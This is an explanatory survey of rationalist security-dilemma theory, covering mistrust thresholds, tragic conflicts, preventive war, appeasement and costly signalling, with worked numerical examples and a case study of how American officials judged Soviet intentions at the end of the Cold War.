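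Two articles from the 1990s dispute the claim that rational security seekers end up fighting each other. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller argued that Waltz's neorealism leaves out the states that cause conflict, which are those that want more than they have. He reasoned that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, none would have anything to fear. Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), subtitled *Why security seekers do not fight each other*, accepted that states may start out uncertain about each other's motives but argued that real security seekers can usually show that they only want security. Acharya and Ramsay cite both articles as examples of motivational realism, which explains conflict by what states want.

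The argument that fear is enough to cause war has four steps:

1. The states involved want only security.
2. Neither can be certain that the other wants only security.
3. Their doubts are large enough to make hostility the best choice.
4. Hostility leads to war.

Schweller objects that states need a reason to doubt each other, and that only expansionist states can give them one. Kydd thinks these doubts rarely stay large enough to matter. Fearon raises the separate problem of how hostility turns into war.

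Kydd's argument relies partly on democracies debating their foreign policy in public, where other governments can follow it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree that democracies may communicate better, and add that democratic leaders may have less to gain from aggression. If other states recognize this, mistrust falls. But free media and open elections also give an outlet to rumours, conspiracy theories and extremists, which can make a peaceful country look dangerous.

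### When a quarter of actors are greedy

Suppose a quarter of all actors are greedy, everybody knows this, and actors are paired at random. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, the trust threshold is 0.20. Every security seeker has a mistrust of 0.25, which matches the true share of greedy actors but exceeds the threshold for peace, so all pairs are hostile.

| Pair | Share of hostile pairs |
|---|---|
| Two security seekers | 56% |
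| A security seeker and a greedy actor | 38% |
| Two greedy actors | 6% |

More than half of the hostile pairs contain nobody who would exploit a restrained opponent. Schweller is still right that the conflict needs greedy actors, because without them, actors with accurate beliefs about the population would not mistrust each other. But the greedy actors only have to exist somewhere in the population, not in the pair that comes into conflict.

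If the greedy share m is above the threshold m*, pairs of security seekers make up (1 − m)² of all hostile pairs. This share is largest just above the threshold, where it is 64% if m* is 0.20 but only 25% if m* is 0.50. With calibrated beliefs and no other information, security seekers can therefore make up most hostile pairs only if the threshold is below about 0.29. Fear causes the most fighting between security seekers when striking first brings a large gain or being struck first brings a very large loss.

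Miscalibrated beliefs can do more damage. If everybody thought that a quarter of actors were greedy when none were, every hostile pair would consist of two security seekers. Waltz's argument could then work without any expansionist states, but it would need an explanation of why the mistake lasted.

In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states can end up fighting without suspecting each other of greed, but only if they have private information about whether military technology favours attack.

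### What better information does

In chapter 3 of his 2005 book, as in his 1997 spiral model, Kydd assumes that each side receives a signal, which may be wrong, about the other's type. Security seekers therefore sometimes fight each other by mistake. Kydd calls these conflicts tragic and concludes that they are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves".

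Suppose inspectors publish a report on every actor, and both sides in a pair read both reports. If a quarter of actors are greedy and the reports are 75% accurate, a favourable report lowers mistrust from 0.25 to 0.10, and an unfavourable one raises it to 0.50. Two security seekers can now keep the peace if both have favourable reports, which happens in 56% of such pairs. The other 44% remain hostile, as do all pairs with a greedy member.

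The next table gives the share of conflicts that are tragic, assuming the sides keep the peace whenever they can. A pair counts as in conflict if either side acts hostilely.

| Accuracy of reports | Tragic share if 25% are greedy | Tragic share if 5% are greedy |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 56% | 0% |
| 75% | 36% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 64% |
| 99% | 2% | 16% |

When a quarter of actors are greedy, the tragic share falls steadily as the reports improve, as Kydd expected. When only 5% are greedy and there are no reports, there are no tragic conflicts, because mistrust is already low enough for peace. Reports that are 75% accurate change nothing, since an unfavourable one raises mistrust only to 0.14. But at 90% accuracy, an unfavourable report raises it to 0.32, enough to end the peace. Out of 100 actors, the inspectors then report unfavourably on between four and five greedy ones and between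 nine and ten peaceful ones, so most of the actors they cause others to mistrust are peaceful.

Kydd is right that very good information makes tragic conflicts a small share of all conflicts. At ordinary levels of accuracy, their share depends heavily on how many greedy actors there are, and better information can increase the share.

Peace is harder still when information is private. If each side sees only the report on its rival, it must also worry that a peaceful rival has read an unfavourable report about it. If a quarter of actors are greedy, reports must be about 85% accurate before any peace is possible. At 75% accuracy, all pairs are hostile and the tragic share stays at 56%.

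### Whether states keep what they learn

Kydd also expected beliefs to improve over time, writing that "convergence on correct beliefs is more likely than convergence on incorrect beliefs". This implies that security seekers should eventually recognize each other in most cases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that this may not happen if memories are short. In their model of conflict cycles, beliefs never settle and can stay far from the truth for long periods.

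By their earlier numbers, about a third of hostile rounds are between two security seekers when 10% of actors are greedy. In that case, 81% of pairs consist of two security seekers, which spend about 11.6% of rounds in mutual hostility even when mistakes are extremely rare. The other 19% of pairs include a greedy actor, and all their rounds involve some hostility. Of every 100 rounds, about 28.4 are therefore hostile, and about 9.4 of those are between two security seekers. Making mistakes rarer doesn't reduce this share.

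With full memories, the answer is closer to Kydd's, because fewer misreadings mean fewer permanent traps. Pairs of security seekers make up about 18% of the pairs that stay in conflict if 5% of restrained acts look hostile, and about 4% if 1% do.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider their result closer to the views of Waltz and Mearsheimer than to Kydd's. That is fair on persistence, but a third is a minority, and the example assumes that each generation remembers almost nothing. A foreign ministry with good archives should do better, unless it recorded its own restraint without learning how its rival saw it.

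### Why the two sides don't strike a bargain

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (2009, first published in 1995) asked why states would fight when war is costly for both. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 1, where war costs each side 0.1, two evenly matched states would each expect 0.4 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the states fail to agree on one of these divisions, and not only that they fear each other or that nobody can stop them from fighting.

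States buy and sell things they might otherwise fight over. Fearon cites evidence that threats in the US Senate made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana. The bargain is simpler for two security seekers, since each only has to leave the other alone.

Fearon argues that the failure has essentially two rational explanations. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

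Private information can cause war. Suppose again that war is worth 0.6 to a strong challenger and 0.4 to a weak one, and that 30% of challengers are strong. If the defender offers 0.6 of the territory, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers only 0.4, weak challengers accept and strong ones fight, which gives the defender 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 on average. The defender therefore rationally makes the lower offer, even though this carries a 30% chance of war. A strong challenger can't avoid the war by saying that it is strong, because a weak one would say so too.

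The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 may be an example. Many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, perhaps because the Japanese concealed its quality. Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, judged it more accurately. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by revealing what it was hiding, which would probably have helped Russia prepare.

In these examples, states fight over how much each will get, and neither needs to fear a surprise attack. In the two-type game, by contrast, the hidden information is whether the other side is greedy. Two security seekers would keep a promise of restraint, but a greedy type would make the same promise.

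A mediator may not solve this problem. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that mediators who hear each side's private information about its strength, and can commit to how they will use it, are sometimes as effective as mediators who can enforce a settlement. But they also cite Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that even such mediators fail when each side's private information concerns only its own payoffs, as it does in the game of mistrust. If mediators can't commit in this way and want only peace, they will tell both sides not to fight whatever the mediators know, so neither side learns anything from their advice.

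Mistrust matters in the two-type game because promises don't bind. Enforcement would solve the problem without revealing anybody's type. A greedy type also prefers mutual restraint to mutual hostility, so both types would sign a treaty of restraint if a court could enforce it. Fearon makes a similar point about the security dilemma in general: without anarchy, states could commit to using their weapons only for defence.

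A first-strike advantage can also make commitment impossible. In the territorial dispute, suppose that whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Each side then expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the territory can give both sides that much. Both would prefer an even split to a simultaneous war, which is worth 0.4 to each, but neither can commit to not attacking. In the standard payoffs, g is 2, so both states count as greedy types even if neither wants the territory for its own sake.

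If a first strike wins only 55% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.45, which is less than an even split. On the standard scale, g and l are both 0.5, so the two states can keep the peace at any level of mistrust up to 0.50. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell had denied that rational adversaries could develop a reciprocal fear of surprise attack in such cases. The later models of private costs and private estimates show that they can, but only when each side is unsure of something the other knows.

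A state may also be unable to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, which can give its rival a motive for preventive war.

### Arming, hostility and war

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between states arming without threatening each other, having a hostile relationship without fighting, and going to war. The payoff table counts both arming and attacking as hostility. Waltz's "state of war" is also ambiguous, because in Hobbes's sense it means that fighting could break out at any time, not that anyone is fighting.

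In Fearon's 2018 model, states arm to deter each other even though they have no doubt about each other's territorial aims, which shows why arming must be explained separately from fighting. Suppose each state must spend 10% of its income to deter an unarmed rival, plus half of whatever share its rival spends. If x is the share that each spends, then x = 0.10 + 0.5x, so each spends 20% of its income on deterrence even though they never fight.

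The models of fear differ in the same way. Each shows security seekers reaching a particular outcome under particular conditions.

| Model | What security seekers may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Baliga and Sjöström's arms race | Arm | Each side's cost of arming is private, and low costs are common enough |
| Chassang and Padró i Miquel's strategic risk | Attack | Private estimates of the benefits of peace, with l greater than 1 − g |
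| Kydd's 1997 spiral model | Arm, then go to war | Private messages about motives and an advantage to striking first |

Pairs of security seekers can therefore make up a large share of hostile relationships but a much smaller share of wars. In the earlier population, a quarter of actors are greedy and all pairs are hostile. Suppose hostility leads to war in 10% of pairs of security seekers, who gain nothing from conquest, and in 40% of pairs with a greedy member. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 56 of the 563 pairs of security seekers go to war, as do about 175 of the other 437. Pairs of security seekers are thus 56% of hostile pairs but only 24% of the pairs that go to war.

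With numbers like these, most rivalries could come from fear, as Waltz and Mearsheimer argue, even if most wars involve a greedy state, as Kydd and Schweller argue. Each side would have to give up any claim about the other outcome.

Historians would struggle to measure the real shares because they disagree about motives even in the best-documented cases. Many scholars think that no European leader wanted a major war in 1914, which would make the First World War tragic in Kydd's sense. Fearon points out that an important school of historians thinks Germany did want it. He also cites the historian Luigi Albertini's conclusion that in late July 1914 the German chancellor was trying to convince Britain that Germany was working for peace, so that Russia would get the blame. If Albertini is right, the German government deliberately created some of the evidence that it was a security seeker.

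## Uncertainty about future intentions and changes of type

Even if the British government had known exactly what Germany wanted in 1904, it would not have known what Germany would want in 1914. The models described so far leave this problem out, because in them an actor's type stays the same for the whole game.

### Motives and intentions

A state's motives are what it wants, and its intentions are what it plans to do. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief for the journal *International Security*, Rosato defines intentions as plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He argues that motives are a poor guide to intentions, since a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. In the two-type game, a security seeker whose mistrust is above the threshold likewise intends to be hostile.

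Type is closer to motive, but it also depends on strength. Suppose a state would gain 2 from winning a war of conquest and nothing from losing one, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.6 either way. If it would win half the time, its g is 0.4, which makes it a security seeker. If it would win 90% of the time, its g is 1.2, which makes it a greedy type, even though its goals are the same. In *Correspondence*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) debate what China wants, and one objection is that Beijing has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals haven't changed.

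### How long certainty lasts

Suppose North is certain that South is a security seeker today, but South has a 3% chance of turning greedy in any year and never turns back. After T years, North's mistrust is

m = 1 − 0.97^T.

This is 0.19 after seven years, 0.22 after eight and 0.26 after ten. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, it passes the trust threshold of 0.20 in the eighth year. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, it doesn't pass the threshold of 0.50 until the twenty-third year.

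The formula assumes that North learns nothing in the meantime. In the two-type game, a greedy South acts hostilely at once, so each peaceful year proves that South had not yet become greedy, and North's mistrust never rises above 3%. A real government might hide its new aims for a while. If a greedy South has a chance d of revealing itself each year, North's mistrust levels off at 0.03/d after many peaceful years, as long as d is above 0.03.

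| Chance per year that a greedy South reveals itself | Year in which mistrust passes 0.20 | Level that mistrust approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8th | 100% |
| 10% | 12th | 30% |
| 50% | Never | 6% |
| 100% | Never | 3% |

North can therefore trust a peaceful South indefinitely if a greedy South would have at least a 15% chance of revealing itself each year. North can also maintain this trust without learning anything if greedy states turn peaceful again often enough. If they have a 15% chance of turning peaceful each year, mistrust never rises above 0.17.

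### The argument for pessimism

Mearsheimer's assumption that states can never be certain of each other's intentions covers future intentions too. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) defended the stronger claim that great powers cannot even be confident about them.

1. Only a handful of people know a state's plans, even in a democracy, and they can keep them secret or lie.
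2. Outsiders can observe a state's political system, ideology, weapons and past conduct, but all of these fit both peaceful and aggressive plans.
3. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states may have reason to look aggressive in order to deter attack.
4. Plans can change when new leaders take over, or when the same leaders reconsider because power, technology or alliances have shifted.
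5. Great powers therefore cannot be confident that their rivals are peaceful and will stay so.
6. A state without this confidence sees any unfavourable shift in power as a threat, so it competes.

Rosato supports the second step with several cases. Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, so a shared ideology does not guarantee peace. Delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. In his 2021 book, Rosato adds cases in which historians see mutual trust, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time and Britain and the United States during their rapprochement. He argues that these states too mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

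Copeland shares Glaser's rationalist starting point and raises a similar concern. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that dominant military powers that fear a deep decline are the states most likely to start major wars. Such a state cannot know what a currently peaceful neighbour will want after growing stronger, so it may attack that neighbour now.

One reply to Rosato is that many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose North's mistrust starts at 0.50 and South then does five reassuring things, each twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy type. If the five clues are independent, North's mistrust falls to 0.03. But if a greedy South that faked one clue would fake all five, the five are no stronger evidence than one, and mistrust falls only to 0.33. Rosato rejects this reply in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book. Whether he is right depends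 on how hard it is to fake several different kinds of evidence at once.

In the same chapter he denies that a state's present intentions are a reliable guide to its future ones. He may be right over a long period. But at a threshold of 0.20, certainty about South's type would be useless after a single year only if South had a more than 20% chance of turning greedy in that year.

In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato's article. Glaser's and Kydd's own theories also give them grounds to reject the last step of his argument, because a state that lacks confidence can still choose restraint if its mistrust is below the trust threshold.

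Hostility also gives up the benefits of peace now to guard against a danger that may never arise. Suppose South attacks as soon as it becomes greedy, and North is hostile from then on. If North starts with restraint, it gets 1 in each peaceful year and loses 2 in the year South turns greedy, for an average total of about 8.0 over ten years. If North is hostile from the beginning, it gets 0. North does well with restraint here because it can change its policy when its beliefs change.

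A pessimist can answer that North may not survive if it wrongly trusts South. If betrayal would do North more than 32 times as much harm as a year's peace does it good, North does better to be hostile from the start, even if the chance of betrayal is only 3% a year. Losing a province is unlikely to be that harmful, but losing independence might be. The disagreement is then about how much harm a state can suffer before it has time to respond.

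### When the other side is getting stronger

Discovering a rival's intentions late is most harmful if the rival has become much stronger by then. Baliga and Sjöström call this danger the Thucydides trap, in which an established power faces a rising one and neither can make a binding long-term promise.

Suppose a declining state holds a territory worth 1 a year for the next ten years. It has an 80% chance of winning a war over the territory this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 = 7.9 to the declining state. If it waits and the rising state is peaceful, it keeps all 10. If the rising state is greedy, it can threaten war next year and demand 0.8 × 9 − 0.1 = 7.1, which leaves the declining state 2.9.

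Let f be the chance that the rising state will be greedy. The declining state attacks now if

10 − 7.1f < 7.9,

so it attacks if f is above about 0.30. If war costs each side 2 instead of 0.1, it attacks only if f is above about 0.77.

A greedy rising state would like to prevent this war. Fighting now is worth only 1.9 to it, so both sides would be better off if it promised to let the declining state keep 8 of the 10. But next year it could get much more by breaking the promise. A rising state that is peaceful now but may not stay peaceful has a similar problem, because it can't make a promise that will bind it after it changes.

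Waiting can still be rational, because it gives the declining state time to learn. In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, Powell (1996) modelled Britain's position in the 1930s as that of a declining state unsure whether a rising state's aims are limited. The declining state prefers concessions to war if those aims are limited, but prefers to fight as early as possible if they are unlimited.

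Suppose 30 of 100 rising states have unlimited aims, while the other 70 would fight for what they want but stop once they had it. Of those 70, 35 are satisfied after one concession, 28 after two, and seven after three.

| When the declining state stands firm | Chance that the rival's aims are unlimited | Unnecessary wars per 100 rivals | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | 30% | 70 | 70% |
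| Second demand | 46% | 35 | 60% |
| Third demand | 81% | 7 | 50% |

In Powell's equilibrium, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions. Appeasement can therefore be a reasonable gamble even when it ends in a war against a stronger enemy. Jervis blamed British policy partly on mistaken beliefs about Hitler, but a government with an accurate estimate of the risk might also have made the early concessions. To establish that Britain made a mistake, a historian has to show that it kept making concessions after the evidence was strong enough to justify stopping.

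Concessions can also strengthen the rival, a problem Baliga and Sjöström call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. A state may prefer to fight if its concessions would make the rival a bigger threat. But if the rival's strength grows smoothly with its wealth and the rival can keep short-term agreements, a series of small deals may still avoid war.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, the threat of preventive war deters a state from arming if its rival can see the investment perfectly. If the rival may miss the investment, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has done so.

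Suppose a state gains 2 if its secret weapons programme succeeds and loses 4 if its rival discovers the programme and attacks. The state will be tempted to start the programme if the chance of discovery is below one in three. The rival loses 4 if it ends up facing the new weapons and 1 if it launches a preventive war, so when it has found no evidence, it will attack only if it thinks the chance that a programme exists is at least one in four.

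If the chance that a state has a programme when there is no evidence of one were above one in four, the rival would always attack, and a state that loses only 3 when attacked without a programme would do better not to start one. If the chance were lower, the rival would never attack without evidence, and the state would always start a programme. The chance is therefore exactly one in four, so three out of four attacks without evidence hit a state that has no programme. If the rival loses only 0.4 from preventive war, that share rises to nine out of ten. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which uncovered no active nuclear programme, fits this pattern.

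This danger can arise even when types are fixed and known. It comes from the rival's uncertainty about what the state has done, so inspections would help more than reassurance about motives.

A declining state has less reason to attack if its decline may never happen, but models of preventive war often treat the coming shift in power as certain. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes the shift uncertain in a model of war and concludes that earlier models predict too many wars. Its tests on data about power shifts and wars between states support the new model.

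### Signals between rising and declining states

Greedy rising states have reason to cooperate until they are stronger, so the conventional view is that a rising state's cooperation is not a credible signal. Yoder examines this view in *The Uncertainty of Decline*. Yoder's later models show how a declining state can make the rising state's cooperation a more credible signal.

Suppose a greedy rising state could seize a port worth 1 but would then lose 3 to the declining state's containment. It waits, as a peaceful state would, so the declining state learns nothing about its type. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder models limited containment short of war and finds that mild opposition from the start gives rising states less reason to send dishonest signals. If the greedy state already loses 2.5 to containment whatever it does, seizing the port adds a loss of only 0.5, less than the port is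 worth, so it seizes the port and reveals its type.

Withdrawing from a region can have the same effect. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, shows that when a declining state withdraws, it removes what held hostile rising states back and can tempt them to challenge the regional order. Suppose a hostile state would lose 3 by challenging the order now. If withdrawal raises what it would gain from 1 to 4, it challenges. A rising state that still cooperates after the withdrawal is therefore probably peaceful.

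Containment hurts peaceful states as well as greedy ones, and withdrawal gives up the region if the rising state is greedy. Both methods reveal only the rising state's current preferences, including what it would do with more power. If those preferences have a 3% chance of changing each year, the probability that they have changed since even a perfect test passes a threshold of 0.20 in the eighth year.

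Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, study a rising state that can partly choose how much power it gains. They find that limited conflict, or the option of it, can prevent a larger war and make assurances more credible. If the declining state can inflict moderate harm, it has an option between full-scale war and accepting whatever the rising state does.

Signals are harder to read if the declining state doesn't know how patient its rival is. Haynes models this uncertainty in *A Question of Costliness*. Suppose a greedy state loses 1 by cooperating today and gains 3 in ten years. A patient government will cooperate, but one that values the future gain at a fifth of its size will not. If 40 of 100 rivals are greedy and half of those are patient, 20 greedy states cooperate alongside 60 peaceful ones, so the declining state's mistrust of a rival that cooperates is 20/80, or 0.25.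 If the declining state knew that a rival was impatient, cooperation would lower its mistrust to zero.

### When treatment changes preferences

In the modeling so far, South turns greedy at the same rate whatever North does. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models a state whose preferences change in response to how the other side treats it. This gives peaceful states a new reason to risk cooperation, and even to continue it after an unfriendly response, because they may win the other side over.

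Suppose North's mistrust is 0.3, and restraint has a 20% chance of turning a greedy South into a security seeker. In the one-shot game, hostility is then worth 0.25 more than restraint. But restraint also has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of converting a greedy South. If later rounds are otherwise unchanged, restraint becomes the better choice once this conversion would bring North more than about four rounds of peace.

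Hostility can make a rival more likely to turn greedy. If South's chance of turning greedy is 3% a year when North treats it well but 10% when North is hostile, the chance that South is greedy after ten years is 26% with good treatment and 65% with hostility. A government that arms because its rival might change could later take the rival's greed as proof that it was right. To tell whether it was, a historian would have to know how the rival would have changed under friendlier treatment.

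However, the possibility of influence doesn't guarantee peace. In the same model, two peaceful states can end up in conflict in new ways. The model also has implications for the dispute over whether American engagement with China was a good policy.

### A changed mind or a new leader

Rosato notes that intentions can change when a new leader takes over or when the current leader has a change of mind. In the models, a change of government can change the actor's type if the actor is the state. If the actor is the leader, a different actor takes over and the old leader's type stays the same. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 can be described either way, as can the retraining of an AI model.

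Two descriptions of a country's future intentions lead a neighbour to the same decision about arming if they give the same probability of greed, but they can explain that probability differently. Suppose 30% of possible leaders are greedy and the neighbour has learned the current leader's type. If the successor is drawn independently, the neighbour's estimate of the probability that the leader is greedy becomes 0.30 when the successor takes office, up from 0 after a peaceful leader or down from 1 after a greedy one. If there is instead an 80% chance that the country picks someone of the same type as before, and a 20% chance that it draws at random, the estimate is 0.06 after a peaceful leader and 0.86 after a greedy one.

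Past behaviour is most useful as a guide to future intentions when the institutions that choose leaders tend to choose similar ones. Rosato accepts that past actions may reveal intentions if the leader, the leader's goals, domestic politics and the international environment all stay the same, but he adds that they rarely do. However, a new leader makes old evidence worthless only if the choice of successor is unrelated to the predecessor's type.

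A change of leader also limits what costly signals can achieve. A leader usually doesn't know who will come next, so even a perfectly honest signal can't reveal the successor's type. Leaders can do more by limiting what their successors could gain from aggression, for example by destroying missiles that would take years to rebuild.

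## The end of the Cold War as a test

In December 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Over the next two years it withdrew its troops from Afghanistan, announced large cuts in its army and did not intervene when people across Eastern Europe threw out their Communist governments. Ronald Reagan, who had called the country an "evil empire" in 1983, said in Moscow in May 1988 that the phrase belonged to "another time, another era". Kydd used these events to illustrate reassurance by costly signals in his 2000 article and, at greater length, in his 2005 book.

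If the reassurance game explains the change, the historical record should contain three things:

1. The Soviet Union makes concessions that a security seeker would accept and a greedy state would usually refuse.
2. American mistrust falls after these concessions, and hardly at all after gestures that a greedy state could easily copy.
3. The United States cooperates on larger matters once its mistrust has fallen.

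Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studied how American officials judged Soviet intentions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), describes a further test of whether they followed Bayes' rule. Rational observers can start with different levels of mistrust, but two who start with the same beliefs should react alike to the same signal. Evidence against a belief should also always weaken it at least a little.

### What Gorbachev gave up

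| Step | Date and size | What a greedy Soviet Union would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests | August 1985 to February 1987 | Very little, since it could resume testing at any time |
| INF Treaty | Signed December 1987; 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | Weapons for threatening Western Europe, and some military secrecy |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan | Announced February 1988, complete a year later; about 100,000 troops | A foothold in the region and a reputation for never abandoning a Communist ally |
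| Troop cuts | Announced December 1988; 500,000 troops | Part of its ability to launch a surprise attack in Europe |
| Acceptance of the revolutions | 1989; six allied governments | Its buffer against the West and its forward bases |

The United States did not join the Soviet halt to nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed testing. Yarhi-Milo considers none of Gorbachev's proposals from 1985 and 1986 costly enough to be informative.

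The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required a larger Soviet concession. As Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) recounts, the Soviets had walked out of the talks at the end of 1983, after two fruitless years, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. Four years later they accepted a treaty that required them to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. The treaty covered all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's missile sites. But a greedy state also had reasons to sign. The treaty removed American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, and American intelligence thought the Soviets would still be able to wage nuclear war as effectively as before.

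The withdrawal from Afghanistan raises a similar doubt, because a greedy state might also leave a war it was failing to win. Moscow kept sending large amounts of aid to the government it left behind.

In announcing the troop cuts at the United Nations, Gorbachev promised to withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe, along with 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft, according to the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a 1999 history published with declassified intelligence estimates. A month earlier, American intelligence analysts had concluded that Moscow would prefer mutual cuts and that an agreement might take years. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, told Congress that anyone who had predicted a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops even a week before the announcement would have been told they were "crazy". The surprise alone did not make the cut reassuring,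 because such a cut might have been just as unexpected from a security seeker.

Moscow lost the most in the revolutions of 1989, but Gorbachev may not have intended to accept that loss. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former Soviet ambassador to Washington, believed that Gorbachev never foresaw losing Eastern Europe. A leader who loosens control over his allies because he expects them to stay loyal has not shown that he would accept losing them. Gorbachev's later decision to keep his troops in their barracks is better evidence, because by then he could see what he was losing. But Sergei Tarasenko, an aide to the Soviet foreign minister, thought that using force might have caused a violent collapse. If he was right, a greedy leader might also have held back.

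### Who changed their minds, and when

Reagan was slow to change his view of Soviet aims. In December 1985, a month after he first met Gorbachev, he said that the new leader was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. Yarhi-Milo finds that Reagan continued to see Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987, when Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on intermediate-range nuclear forces helped change his view and that of Secretary of State George Shultz.

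Two developments in 1988 persuaded both men that Soviet intentions had changed. The first was the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which they took to mean the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet Union's claim that it could intervene wherever it risked losing a Communist ally. Shultz saw the withdrawal as a breach of the principle of "never letting go". The second was domestic reform. Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and independent courts at a Communist Party conference that summer, and the party had published an outline of its plans just before Reagan's visit to Moscow.

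Changes within the Soviet Union had begun to reassure some Americans earlier. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and over the next two years his government allowed far more Soviet Jews to emigrate. Reagan, who had privately given Gorbachev the names of people who wanted to leave, took it as a good sign when some of them received exit permits.

Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared the timing of American leaders' beliefs with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. The beliefs matched domestic change most closely. Leaders decided the Cold War was ending once they thought Gorbachev held liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect them. This finding counts against Kydd's emphasis on the INF Treaty and other foreign concessions, but not against Bayesian learning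 in general, since domestic reforms can be costly signals too.

Yarhi-Milo concludes that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until November 1987, did not change his beliefs about Soviet intentions at all. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given up every "non-negotiable" Soviet demand on INF, but that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs.

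Comparing two imaginary observers can show whether a rational person could have written the same thing. Suppose greedy states are as likely as security seekers to halt nuclear tests, half as likely to leave Afghanistan or cut their troops, and a quarter as likely to sign the INF Treaty or accept the revolutions. One observer starts with a mistrust of 0.90 and the other with 0.99.

| After | First observer's mistrust | Second observer's mistrust |
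|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| INF Treaty | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Troop cuts | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Acceptance of the revolutions | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The second observer could have agreed with all of Weinberger's statement and still followed Bayes' rule. Weinberger would have broken the rule only if his mistrust had not changed even though he thought a greedy state less likely than a non-greedy one to make these concessions. His private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so she relied on his memoirs and interviews, which do not show whether he began with very strong mistrust or refused to learn.

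Reagan poses the opposite problem. With a trust threshold of 0.20, the first observer would not have trusted Moscow until the revolutions of 1989, but Reagan changed his mind in 1988. He must have started with less mistrust, needed less trust, or learned from something not in the table, such as the domestic reforms.

The intelligence agencies were slower than Reagan to change their view of Soviet intentions. Until mid-1989, their joint estimates described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics for winning a breathing space, and they judged Soviet intentions mainly by Soviet military forces. Yarhi-Milo attributes this reliance on military forces to the agencies' specialization in counting weapons. But the estimates also contained an argument that a Bayesian could accept. If a greedy Soviet Union with a failing economy would also have sought relief from the arms race, Soviet concessions were weak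 evidence about Soviet motives. In April 1989 the agencies recorded a disagreement between analysts who still thought the changes were largely tactical and others who saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests.

George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, was warier than Reagan had been the year before, although he had seen more concessions. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, remembered how détente had soured in the 1970s. Scowcroft thought the United Nations speech contained "little of military significance" and that Gorbachev might be more dangerous than his predecessors, whose aggressive moves had at least kept the West alert. In May, Bush said that a new relationship "must be earned". According to the CIA history, his administration set demanding conditions for cooperation and was surprised when the Soviets met them.

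This is how a mistrustful government should behave in the reassurance game. The largest agreements came after Bush's doubts had eased. A united Germany joined NATO in October 1990, a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe followed in November, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991.

The INF Treaty is not evidence that trust led to cooperation, because Reagan signed it before he was convinced that the Soviets could be trusted. But it was a suitable first step for a government that still had doubts. The United States gave up fewer missiles than the Soviet Union and could send inspectors to check Soviet compliance.

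Many people outside government came to see the Soviet Union as less threatening before Bush did. In April 1989 George Kennan, a leading American expert on the Soviet Union, told the Senate that it was no longer a military threat, and the *New York Times* declared the Cold War over. Public approval of Reagan's Soviet policy had also surged when he moderated it. But such polls are weak evidence about mistrust, because people can approve of negotiating with a country they think is greedy.

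### Economic decline and American pressure

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas ended the Cold War but only a few simple accounts of the material incentives facing Moscow. They argue that the Soviet economy had fallen so far behind that the country could no longer afford its rivalry with the West. That burden lowers the payoff from mutual hostility for both a greedy and a peaceful Soviet Union, so either might retreat.

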